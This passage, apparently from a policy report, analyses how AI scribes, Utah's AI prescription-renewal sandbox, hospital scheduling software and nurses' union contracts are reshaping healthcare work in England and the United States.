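English hospitals seem to be well behind American ones. A private tracker, Concordance's *NHS Adoption · Coverage Map*, counted scribes at 13 of 205 NHS trusts in March 2026. It relies partly on the trusts' own announcements and may miss small projects, but only a very large undercount would explain the gap with the 62.6% of American Epic hospitals. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes uptake in the NHS as rapid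 but uneven.

The device rule probably explains some of the difference. A hospital trust buys software through committees and contracts, so it cannot ignore a letter from NHS England as easily as a GP with a smartphone can. But the rule did not prevent large projects. While it was in force, hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire agreed to give scribes to more than 10,000 clinicians over four years, as IT Brief UK's *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians* (2026) reported.

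American providers also have more to gain financially. They usually earn a fee for each visit, so half an extra visit a week adds about 23 paid visits over a 46-week working year. An English general practice gets most of its income based on how many patients are on its list, so finishing notes sooner brings in little extra money.

Record systems also affect the adoption of scribes. The record-system vendor Epic offered its customers 12 scribes through its marketplace in June 2025. In Derksen's survey, only 55% of current users had a scribe integrated with their computer system, and the others presumably had to copy notes across. NHS England still expects hospitals to buy integrated products, and ending the device requirement does not connect scribes to record systems.

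Adoption also varies widely among American hospitals, although they all operate under the same federal device rules. After adjustment for size, location and other factors, 70% of non-profit hospitals using Epic had adopted a scribe, compared with 45% of government hospitals and 29% of for-profit ones. Adoption was 68% in the quarter of hospitals with the highest operating margins and 58% in the quarter with the lowest. Device rules probably don't explain all of the difference between the United States and England, since adoption varies this much with ownership and finances within the United States.

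If use of scribes rises after the reversal of July 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the lighter rule, national support or new money caused the increase. NHS England is also setting up national support for hospitals that adopt scribes, and favours integrated products within a £10 billion technology programme, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. Morris and colleagues plan to publish an evaluation of four trusts in February 2027, which will measure time saved, how staff use the software and what it costs.

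### Human scribes, coders and nurses

AI note-taking software most directly replaces human scribes, who already attended visits and typed notes for some American physicians. Of the 14 emergency physicians who tried an AI scribe in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, seven preferred it to a human scribe, four preferred a human and three had no preference. Among the eight who had worked with human scribes, four preferred the AI. None of the 14 wanted to go back to writing notes alone.

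The survey is too small to predict what hospitals will do, but it suggests that a human scribe offers something the software does not. A scribe can notice a gesture or ask the physician what they meant. The savings in the trials may not apply to these physicians, because someone else was already writing their notes. For them, the financial benefit would come from saving the scribe's wages.

There is very little evidence on what has happened to human scribes' jobs. Research on AI scribes has focused on short-term results for clinicians, such as documentation time and burnout. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials did not track human scribes, or the medical assistants who in some clinics type up a patient's history before the physician arrives. It is therefore unclear how many employers have dismissed these workers, moved them to other tasks or stopped replacing those who leave. In Derksen's survey,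 a few British GPs said there might be redundancies if AI reduced administrative work.

Medical coders, who turn notes into the codes on a bill, are affected less directly. A scribe can suggest codes as it drafts the note, leaving the coder to check them. Hospitals are also buying AI for coders' departments. In the 2026 survey of 120 health systems, 43% used AI to find gaps in clinical notes. Garewal cites another survey in which 37% of health systems, and 48% of large ones, used generative AI in billing and related work. These figures show that coders' tasks are changing, but not whether hospitals employ fewer coders.

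More detailed notes can also lead to larger bills. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, lists increased revenue among the benefits found in early research. If a physician treats a patient's diabetes and briefly discusses their kidney disease, a hurried note might mention only the diabetes. The AI scribe's draft would include both, which may support a higher charge. The hospital can argue that it is finally billing for all its work, while an insurer can object that it is paying more for the same visit.

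The Wisconsin trial partly supports the hospitals, because diagnosis codes became more accurate with the scribe. But it involved only 66 practitioners, and the health system had planned for compliance with coding rules from the start. A hospital that bought a scribe mainly to raise revenue might get a different result. Coders could become more important in a dispute with an insurer, since someone has to show that the note supports the bill. Many hospitals already expect such disputes, and 45% of the health systems in the billing survey used AI to work on denied claims.

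Nurses have waited longer than physicians for AI scribes. *Beyond human ears* notes that most projects have focused on physicians, although nurses also spend a great deal of time on documentation. A ward nurse's record is harder to draft from speech because much of it covers separate measurements and observations from a whole shift rather than one conversation.

A 2026 survey of 2,240 US nurses by the recruitment company Incredible Health found that their use of AI of all kinds had nearly tripled in a year, but almost half of the users reported saving little or no time. Among nurses whose employers had trained them well, 24% saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without training. Employers that train their nurses may also choose better software, so training might not explain the whole difference. Only 8% of nurses said their employer had a clear AI strategy.

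## AI prescription renewals in Utah

AI scribes leave the final approval to a clinician, but some software renews prescriptions without one. In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A company could therefore break the law by using renewal software, even if the software is very accurate. It needs either a new law or a promise from the authorities not to enforce the existing ones.

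Utah made such a promise to Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot, and announced it on 6 January 2026. The agreement is part of the state's regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets officials temporarily waive particular rules for one company in exchange for safeguards and regular data. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the programme. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to waive it. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

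### Who renews prescriptions now

A prescription for a long-term condition allows a fixed number of refills. When they run out, the patient or the pharmacy asks the clinic for a renewal. In many American clinics, a nurse, medical assistant or pharmacist handles the request first, using a written protocol that a physician has approved. For a blood pressure drug, the protocol might require a visit in the past year and a recent kidney test. If the patient meets the conditions and state law allows, the staff member may renew the drug under the physician's authority. Otherwise the request goes to the physician, and someone calls the patient to book any overdue test or visit.

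Not every renewal gets that much attention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes clinicians covering for colleagues who work through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent results, though it notes that precise national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can also give patients an emergency refill of a current medication without the prescriber's approval. They can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed, but no controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because people may misuse them).

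Doctronic told the state that its software would free physicians for more complex cases and save pharmacists from chasing clinics for renewals. The agreement gives clinic nurses and medical assistants no role. If many patients used the service, these staff would handle fewer renewal requests and could spend more time on overdue tests and visits. They would also have to track drugs renewed by another organisation, which could be difficult because the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

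### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The state published the agreement with "Draft" in the title, although all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025.

Suppose a woman has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the approved list. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it refers her to a Utah-licensed physician.

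Otherwise, the software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks her other medicines for interactions and asks whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It approves the renewal if her answers fit clinical guidelines and refers her to a physician if they raise a concern. She can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. The renewal costs her $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

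The list covers about 190 drugs, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the May memo, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Clinical experts had some riskier drugs removed before the launch, and the state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

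### When a physician has to check

The agreement sets out three phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The first phase was originally due to cover 250 patients in total, and the second another 1,000. The state has since tightened the first limit, and each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the Office's approval before it can advance. The drugs on the original list fall into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, the whole list can move to the second phase only after physicians have checked at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

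The new limit is better, because 250 renewals of allergy pills would reveal little about blood thinners. But 250 is still too few to detect rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none would be about 78% after 250 renewals and 29% after another 1,000. The FDA wanted a far larger study of Sedasys, but renewing a statin is much less dangerous than infusing propofol, so a smaller test is reasonable for most drugs on the list, though less so for blood thinners.

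Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

### The first five months

In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. The table shows these rates as cases per 100 requests.

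| Per 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI referred the patient to a physician | 19 | 9 |

In the nine disputed referrals, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which takes extra time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. In the six disputed renewals, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. These disagreements matter more because in the later phases the pharmacy would receive such prescriptions before any physician had looked at them.

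A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of cases. That measure favours the AI, because the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, even though some second reviewers might have objected to renewals that the first had approved. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement is probably normal variation between doctors.

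The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent check. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of requests. The results would also fall short of the standard that Utah later set for Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric drugs. That standard requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of decisions in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to a Utah Department of Commerce summary.

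About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found that the system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the software from authorising controlled substances.

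The state had no robust evidence of benefit at that point, only favourable comments about round-the-clock access, service in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. Faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths caused by patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, because many of those patients had a valid prescription. Supporters often cite an estimate of 125,000 such deaths a year in the United States. The trial has not yet shown whether its patients take their medicines more regularly.

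Seven months into the programme, a physician still had to approve every renewal. The waiver had removed the legal obstacle, but so far the service had only moved the work to Doctronic's physicians.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

The agreement waives state enforcement and leaves patients' right to sue intact. Doctronic is responsible for operating the software and must protect the state from claims. But in its terms of service, Doctronic told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later guidance bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

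Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name. The Office presents this as guaranteeing that an accountable person is behind each order, and says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Under the Doctronic agreement, which is more lenient, the Division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the named physician may never have seen the case.

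Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors. She says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has brought them to court. She also considers most of the drugs on the list low risk.

### The medical board's objections

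The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians said that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

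The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also suggested that the board had bypassed the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. Relations later improved, and the board set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the Office.

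The board's point about clinical judgement describes good practice better than ordinary practice, since many renewals are already approved by protocol or after a quick look. But a nurse following a protocol can usually open the patient's chart, while Doctronic's software relies mainly on dispensing records and the patient's answers. The May memo acknowledges that a full record is most useful for long-term illness.

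The Office considered making access to the patient's record, or a free video visit, a condition of renewal. It chose to require only that Doctronic recommend these and record why a patient declines. A strict rule would have excluded some of the people the service is meant to help, and by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office also argued that the list of renewable drugs leaves out those for which a record matters most. This argument is less convincing because the memo gives kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a record, and Doctronic can renew both metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine.

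Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards also raised concerns about particular drugs, and these concerns had more effect than the call for suspension. Besides removing flecainide, the Office proposed that the software ask about bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and that patients on them see a physician after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

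Physicians have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but they probably have less to lose from AI renewals than anaesthesiologists had from Sedasys, because American clinics usually earn little from a renewal unless it leads to a visit. Doctronic has a financial interest too, since it also sells video visits for $39 each.

### More pilots and other states

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the Office to continue after that. The programme as a whole has grown. Bruce (2026) reported on 9 October in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. August AI joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions, and the state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

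Two newer agreements go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's software can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it, but two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Expect Fitness can assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. Mello had warned that approving one limited use tends to lead quickly to approval of much broader ones. The new pilots support her prediction, but the state has kept them narrow and, in Nolla's case, required more review than it did for Doctronic.

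No other state appears to have copied the renewal programme yet. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with their own sandboxes. The SANDBOX Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers seek waivers from federal rules lasting up to ten years.

### A federal prescribing bill and an Illinois ban

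Utah's waiver covers only state law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a future administration could decide otherwise. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would settle the federal question by allowing AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, provided that the state concerned permits it and the FDA has authorised the software as a medical device. Utah's agreement does not specifically require device authorisation.

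Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. As of July 2026, federal law still reserved prescribing for licensed professionals. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Illinois, by contrast, has restricted AI in mental health care. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI, and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Licensed therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session.

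The Illinois law covers therapy rather than repeat prescriptions, so it does not directly contradict Utah's policy. The states differ more in how they handle uncertainty. Illinois's ban protects people from unproven chatbots but also prevents supervised trials that might show whether a chatbot could treat them safely. Utah allows such trials and accepts some risk to the patients who take part.

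## Nurses' contracts, layoffs and laws on AI

Utah's medical board could only advise the state to suspend AI prescription renewals. Unionised nurses have more power over their employers, because they can strike for limits on AI and an arbitrator can usually enforce any limits they win. An American union contract often lasts about three years and sets pay, hours and working conditions. Since 2024, several nurses' contracts have also covered AI.

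A nurses' contract can require the hospital to give notice before it introduces an AI tool, or to consult a committee that includes nurses. It can also protect nurses who override the software's recommendations. The hospital may also have to retrain staff whose jobs change, or accept limits on laying them off. Giving notice usually costs a hospital little, but limits on layoffs can remove the savings that led it to buy the software.

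National Nurses United (2024) announced that nurses had ratified new contracts covering more than 8,500 nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states. In February 2026, after a strike in New York City, AJMC (2026) reported AI safeguards at Montefiore and three Mount Sinai hospitals, and Fortune (2026) reported the first such safeguards for about 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh followed in October with a three-year contract (Goldstein, 2026).

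| Hospitals | Agreed | AI terms, as unions and reporters describe them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 HCA hospitals in six states | October 2024 | Nurses have a say in how hospitals introduce AI |
| Montefiore and three Mount Sinai hospitals | February 2026 | Safeguards against AI |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | February 2026 | Safeguards on the use of AI |
| Allegheny General | October 2026 | Protection of staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement |

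These descriptions leave out the details that matter most in a dispute, such as how much notice a hospital must give or what happens to a nurse whose job is eliminated.

### Twelve layoffs at Montefiore

Montefiore Medical Center, in the Bronx, laid off 12 nurses on 12 July 2026, about five months after its nurses ratified their contract. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) describes their work as utilisation review. These nurses read patients' records and show insurers that the care was medically necessary and eligible for coverage. An insurer that isn't persuaded can refuse to pay the hospital.

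The New York State Nurses Association says that software from Datavant replaced 12 of its members at Montefiore. Montefiore describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said that when she and her colleagues came back from a strike, their workflows had changed without explanation. The union contacted management, and about three months later everyone in the department received 45 days' notice.

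The union considers the layoffs a breach of the new contract. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president at Montefiore, called its claims "inaccurate and misleading" and said the hospital always invests in technology to improve care. The statement that TechSpot quotes gives no other reason for the layoffs.

It is unclear how much of the job the software can do. Shuler said the work often involved complex discussions, such as those about changes in medication or plans for discharge. A program could collect the records and fill in the forms, but someone would still have to explain to an insurer why a patient needed another night in hospital. If Montefiore gave those conversations to other staff, it eliminated the job partly through software and partly through reorganisation.

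It is also unclear whether the contract covers this work. A safeguard written to protect patient care might not apply to a department that the hospital considers administrative, even though its nurses use clinical knowledge all day. The union would say that the hospital employed nurses for this work because it requires that knowledge.

Regulators were unlikely to delay the software, because purely administrative programs need neither device authorisation nor a billing code. Montefiore would also keep any saving in wages, unlike the hospitals that considered Sedasys. The union contract was therefore probably the main formal limit on the software, and it did not prevent the layoffs. The nurses got notice of the layoffs but, according to Shuler, no explanation of the earlier change in their work. TechSpot's report does not mention any offer of retraining or another post.

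The union has also pointed to Datavant's reported ties to the data company Palantir, and to a $900,000 settlement over a data breach in 2024. These are reasonable concerns about patients' privacy, but they don't affect whether the layoffs broke the contract.

### A staffing guarantee in Pittsburgh

Nurses at Allegheny General complained mainly that staffing had not kept up with a growing number of older and sicker patients, and did not publicly object to any particular AI tool. Their bargaining unit has about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. On 15 October, 99% of those voting authorised a strike. Eleven days later, the nurses ratified a contract that raises pay by nearly 16% on average and runs until October 2029.

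The contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) links the agreement to healthcare workers' growing concern about AI in medical decisions. The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, welcomed the contract in a statement about pay and benefits that did not mention AI. Goldstein's summary of the AI agreement lists terms on staffing ratios and clinical judgement but none on retraining.

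The promise on staffing ratios could greatly affect what AI is worth to the hospital. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and one nurse for every five, so six nurses work each 12-hour shift. If new software saved each nurse two hours, the total would be 12 hours, or one nurse's whole shift. The hospital could then run the ward with five nurses and save a salary, but a fixed ratio would require it to keep all six. The nurses would have more time for their patients, and the hospital would have to justify the software by better care, shorter stays or fewer resignations.

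This guarantee resembles the rule that kept an anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys, which also removed much of the machine's labour saving. But the guarantee protects patients if the software saves less time than its seller promised, which is a real risk. In the largest study, AI scribes saved physicians about 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled care. A hospital that had already cut one of six nurses because it expected to save two hours would leave the other five with more work than before.

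### HCA's scheduling software

HCA Healthcare, a for-profit company with more than 180 hospitals, uses a program called Timpani to schedule nurses' shifts. *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that HCA developed the program with Palantir. Managers used to do most of the scheduling by hand.

HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes how the scheduling program combines nurses' preferences and requests for time off, often entered on a phone, with each nurse's skills and the unit's scheduling rules. The program then runs through millions of possible schedules and chooses the best one. It is meant to put a suitable mix of experienced and newer nurses on each shift. It also takes expected patient demand into account, according to the American Medical Association's *How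 HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*.

Managers seem to gain the most. In *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, HCA executive Michael Schlosser reports that the time spent on scheduling at one site fell to two or three hours per cycle. He does not name the tool, but it was in use across more than 1,000 nursing departments. HCA also says Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests for particular days off.

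Many nurses have complained about Timpani, HCA's AI scheduling program. 1199SEIU's *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026) lists complaints from talks covering 19 HCA hospitals in Florida. Workers said that Timpani denied them paid leave, ignored their preferences and moved their shifts to times that clashed with personal commitments. In October, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported similar complaints from several locations, along with concerns about staffing. Nurses interviewed for the AI Now Institute's November report on nursing said the program had given someone six shifts in a row and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

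HCA's 98% figure and the complaints can both be accurate. About 7,000 people used Timpani each day in April 2025. If each of them asked for two days off in a schedule, a 2% refusal rate would mean 280 refusals per schedule. The figure also covers only requests for days off, not how often managers changed a shift after publishing it or whether a unit had enough nurses.

Some of the trouble may come from understaffing rather than the software. A scheduling program can only distribute the nurses a hospital has. If a unit needs ten nurses and eight are available, every schedule leaves a gap or overworks somebody. A manager who made that choice by hand had to defend it to the nurse concerned, but with Timpani the nurse may not know whom to argue with.

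At TriStar Hendersonville, an HCA hospital in Tennessee, staff worried about errors by the scheduling program, and the director, Chesaney Leach, promised to review the schedules herself. The developers also asked staff for feedback and fixed faults. A practical nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida said she took a couple of weeks to get used to the program and then found it more convenient than the old system. These accounts come from HCA's own magazine, and HCA had good reason to choose satisfied staff. But they suggest that a manager with the time and authority to correct a schedule could prevent many of the problems that nurses report elsewhere.

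### What AI Now found, and from whom

In the AI Now report, Wells and Park closely examine Timpani, Epic's AI charting software, and Oxevision, a patient-monitoring device. They also compiled an inventory of the AI that a nurse may encounter in a working day. They started with tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after a workshop. They left out older scores such as the Braden scale, which add up points by fixed rules, because those do not learn patterns from data.

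The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose shift combines several real nurses' experiences. She had asked for the night off, but all week she could find nobody able to override the scheduling system. During the shift, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her to send her to a patient at risk of falling. She corrects AI-generated summaries and orders, and an "AI nurse" on a screen fails to understand an older patient's accent when it tries to explain his discharge. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

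格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the study, reports that Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and that about 60 nurses attended the workshop. The focus groups averaged two nurses each, so they were closer to joint interviews. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United.

Wells and Park's main finding is that hospitals are introducing AI quickly, often without telling nurses what is changing. They also found little independent evidence that the tools do what their sellers claim. They argue that testing tools against technical benchmarks is too narrow, because a tool can work as designed and still shift tasks onto nurses or take decisions away from them.

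Wells and Park also dispute the usual reason for buying scheduling software. HCA says an industry-wide staff shortage helped lead it to develop Timpani, but Wells and Park argue that there is no shortage of nurses and that hospitals employ too few in order to save money. If they are right, better scheduling mainly helps a hospital manage with fewer nurses than it should have, whereas in a real shortage it helps patients by putting the available nurses where they are needed. Whether there is a shortage probably varies by region and specialty, and focus groups with 16 nurses cannot settle the question.

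HCA objected that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure how well its software works. Wells and Park accept that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are, or to compare types of hospital. The participants' union is also a committed opponent of hospital AI. Cathy Kennedy, one of its presidents, told Tech Policy Press that the union's suspicion dates from the early 2000s and grew out of its fight against earlier algorithmic tools. The AI Now Institute also campaigns on the subject, and describes its health research as "action-oriented".

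The study is still useful evidence that particular problems occur. The complaints about Timpani are more credible because members of 1199SEIU, a different union, made similar ones. However, 1199SEIU was bargaining with HCA at the time, and complaints about software can strengthen a union's case for more staff.

### Helping to design the tools

Some employers involve staff before they introduce a tool. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit health system, help shape AI investments and tool design. In KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026), Schlosser describes the same approach at HCA, which involves nurses from the beginning as the product's users.

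Timpani, HCA's scheduling program, shows what consulting staff can achieve. Its developers began by asking staff at a hospital in Orlando about their scheduling problems. Nurses wanted the mix of experience and licences on a shift to come first, and the developers built this into the program. Staff also asked for the phone app, which became its most popular feature. Yet HCA's nurses have made some of the strongest complaints about AI. Helping to design a scheduling program is different from deciding how many nurses a unit employs or whether a manager may refuse leave. An employer can also ignore advice it asked for, whereas a union can enforce a contract.

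Kaiser's record is also mixed. It sent its deterioration alerts to specially trained remote nurses, in a programme that probably saved lives. But The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) describes software that monitors Kaiser's call-centre nurses, who advise patients by telephone. Seven current and former nurses said Kaiser tracks the length of their calls and uses software to predict whether they are being unproductive. AI has also rated their empathy and tone of voice.

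According to these nurses, managers routinely criticise anyone who spends more than 15 minutes with a caller. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived. She knew the call would raise her average for weeks. Another nurse, worried about her monthly score, cut short her conversation with a woman who had just learned she was dying of cancer.

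Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance, and says that people review the output of its call-centre tools. But Sanchez says she has accompanied colleagues to evaluation meetings where the only criticism was the length of a call, though she has not seen anyone lose a job over it. The monthly scores and the records of those meetings would show who is right.

Monitoring seems to bother nurses well beyond Kaiser. In September, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reported a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their employers tracked their behaviour. That tracking could be anything from a log of who opened a patient's record to a score for tone of voice, so the figure is weak evidence of how many nurses work under the kind of pressure Kaiser's nurses describe.

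The California Nurses Association began bargaining with Kaiser in July for 25,000 nurses, about 1,000 of them in call centres. Its members had struck for a day in March over AI and had picketed the previous autumn. At an earlier protest, Kaiser told 404 Media that its AI tools "don't make medical decisions". That may be true of both the alerts and the call-centre software, but it doesn't address nurses' worries about performance scores. A union contract term about "AI" in general would also treat different tools alike, restricting a warning system that helps patients as much as a program that rates nurses' voices.

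### Titles and overrides in state law

Most US nurses do not belong to a union, so a state law can protect many more of them than a union contract can. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, forbids any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, to use titles such as registered nurse or nurse practitioner. California's Assembly Bill 489, passed the same year, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

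These laws protect the standing of the profession, and they protect patients from mistaking a program for a person with a nurse's training and licence. But they regulate only what a company calls its software. An Oregon hospital that used the "AI nurse" in Wells and Park's story would have to rename it, but could keep using it to discharge patients. Title laws are therefore unlikely to slow adoption much, except perhaps by making such products harder to market.

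Protecting nurses who overrule the software could matter more. In July 2026 California's legislature was considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override an automated recommendation about care. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used software to predict patients' outcomes or needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The survey is old and the union had an interest in the result, but a score that nurses cannot change is a problem if managers use it to decide how many nurses a ward gets.

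A legal right to override may be hard to use in practice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. Because of the flag, the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take the patient to a room immediately. A nurse who objects to such an instruction has to disagree with a senior colleague as well as with a computer. A useful law or contract would need to cover instructions prompted by an alert, while still holding nurses responsible for careless overrides.

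### Does bargaining slow useful tools?

Employers can argue that every extra committee and notice period delays tools that would help patients. If so, unionised hospitals should adopt tools later than others. Unions reply that a tool works better when the people who use it have helped to introduce it, in which case unionised hospitals should abandon fewer tools and their staff should make more use of the ones they have.

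So far there is little sign that nurses' contracts have greatly delayed the adoption of AI. HCA expanded Timpani from nine sites in 2023 to more than 130 hospitals by November 2026, although 17 of its hospitals had signed contracts in 2024 giving nurses a say over new technology. Staff at some unionised hospitals complain about Timpani, so it is clearly in use there. However, those 17 hospitals are about 9% of HCA's total, so Timpani could have spread nearly as fast even if the contracts had delayed it at all of them. Contracts may also have an unseen effect if managers decide against buying a tool because they expect nurses to oppose it.

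The evidence that staff involvement helps comes mostly from employers. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that nurses at Mercy Health spent 83% less time on end-of-shift notes after a rollout led by frontline nurses. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, and its report does not compare Mercy with a hospital that introduced the same software without nurses in charge. Mercy's managers also chose to involve their nurses, so the result may not apply where a union has forced a reluctant employer to consult.

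A promise of consultation doesn't guarantee much either. In a statement on the 2024 HCA contracts, quoted in Awesome Capital's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* (2024), National Nurses United said nurses would "have a say in the implementation of new technology". Two years later, members of the union told Wells and Park that hospitals often bring in AI without explaining what will change. Some of these nurses may have worked at hospitals without such a contract, but the union itself still objects to Timpani and to Palantir's part in it.

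Nurses' use of AI has nearly tripled in a year, so bargaining over it has not turned them against AI in general. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that many of them use general chatbots, which their hospitals may not have chosen and over which a contract with the hospital has little influence.

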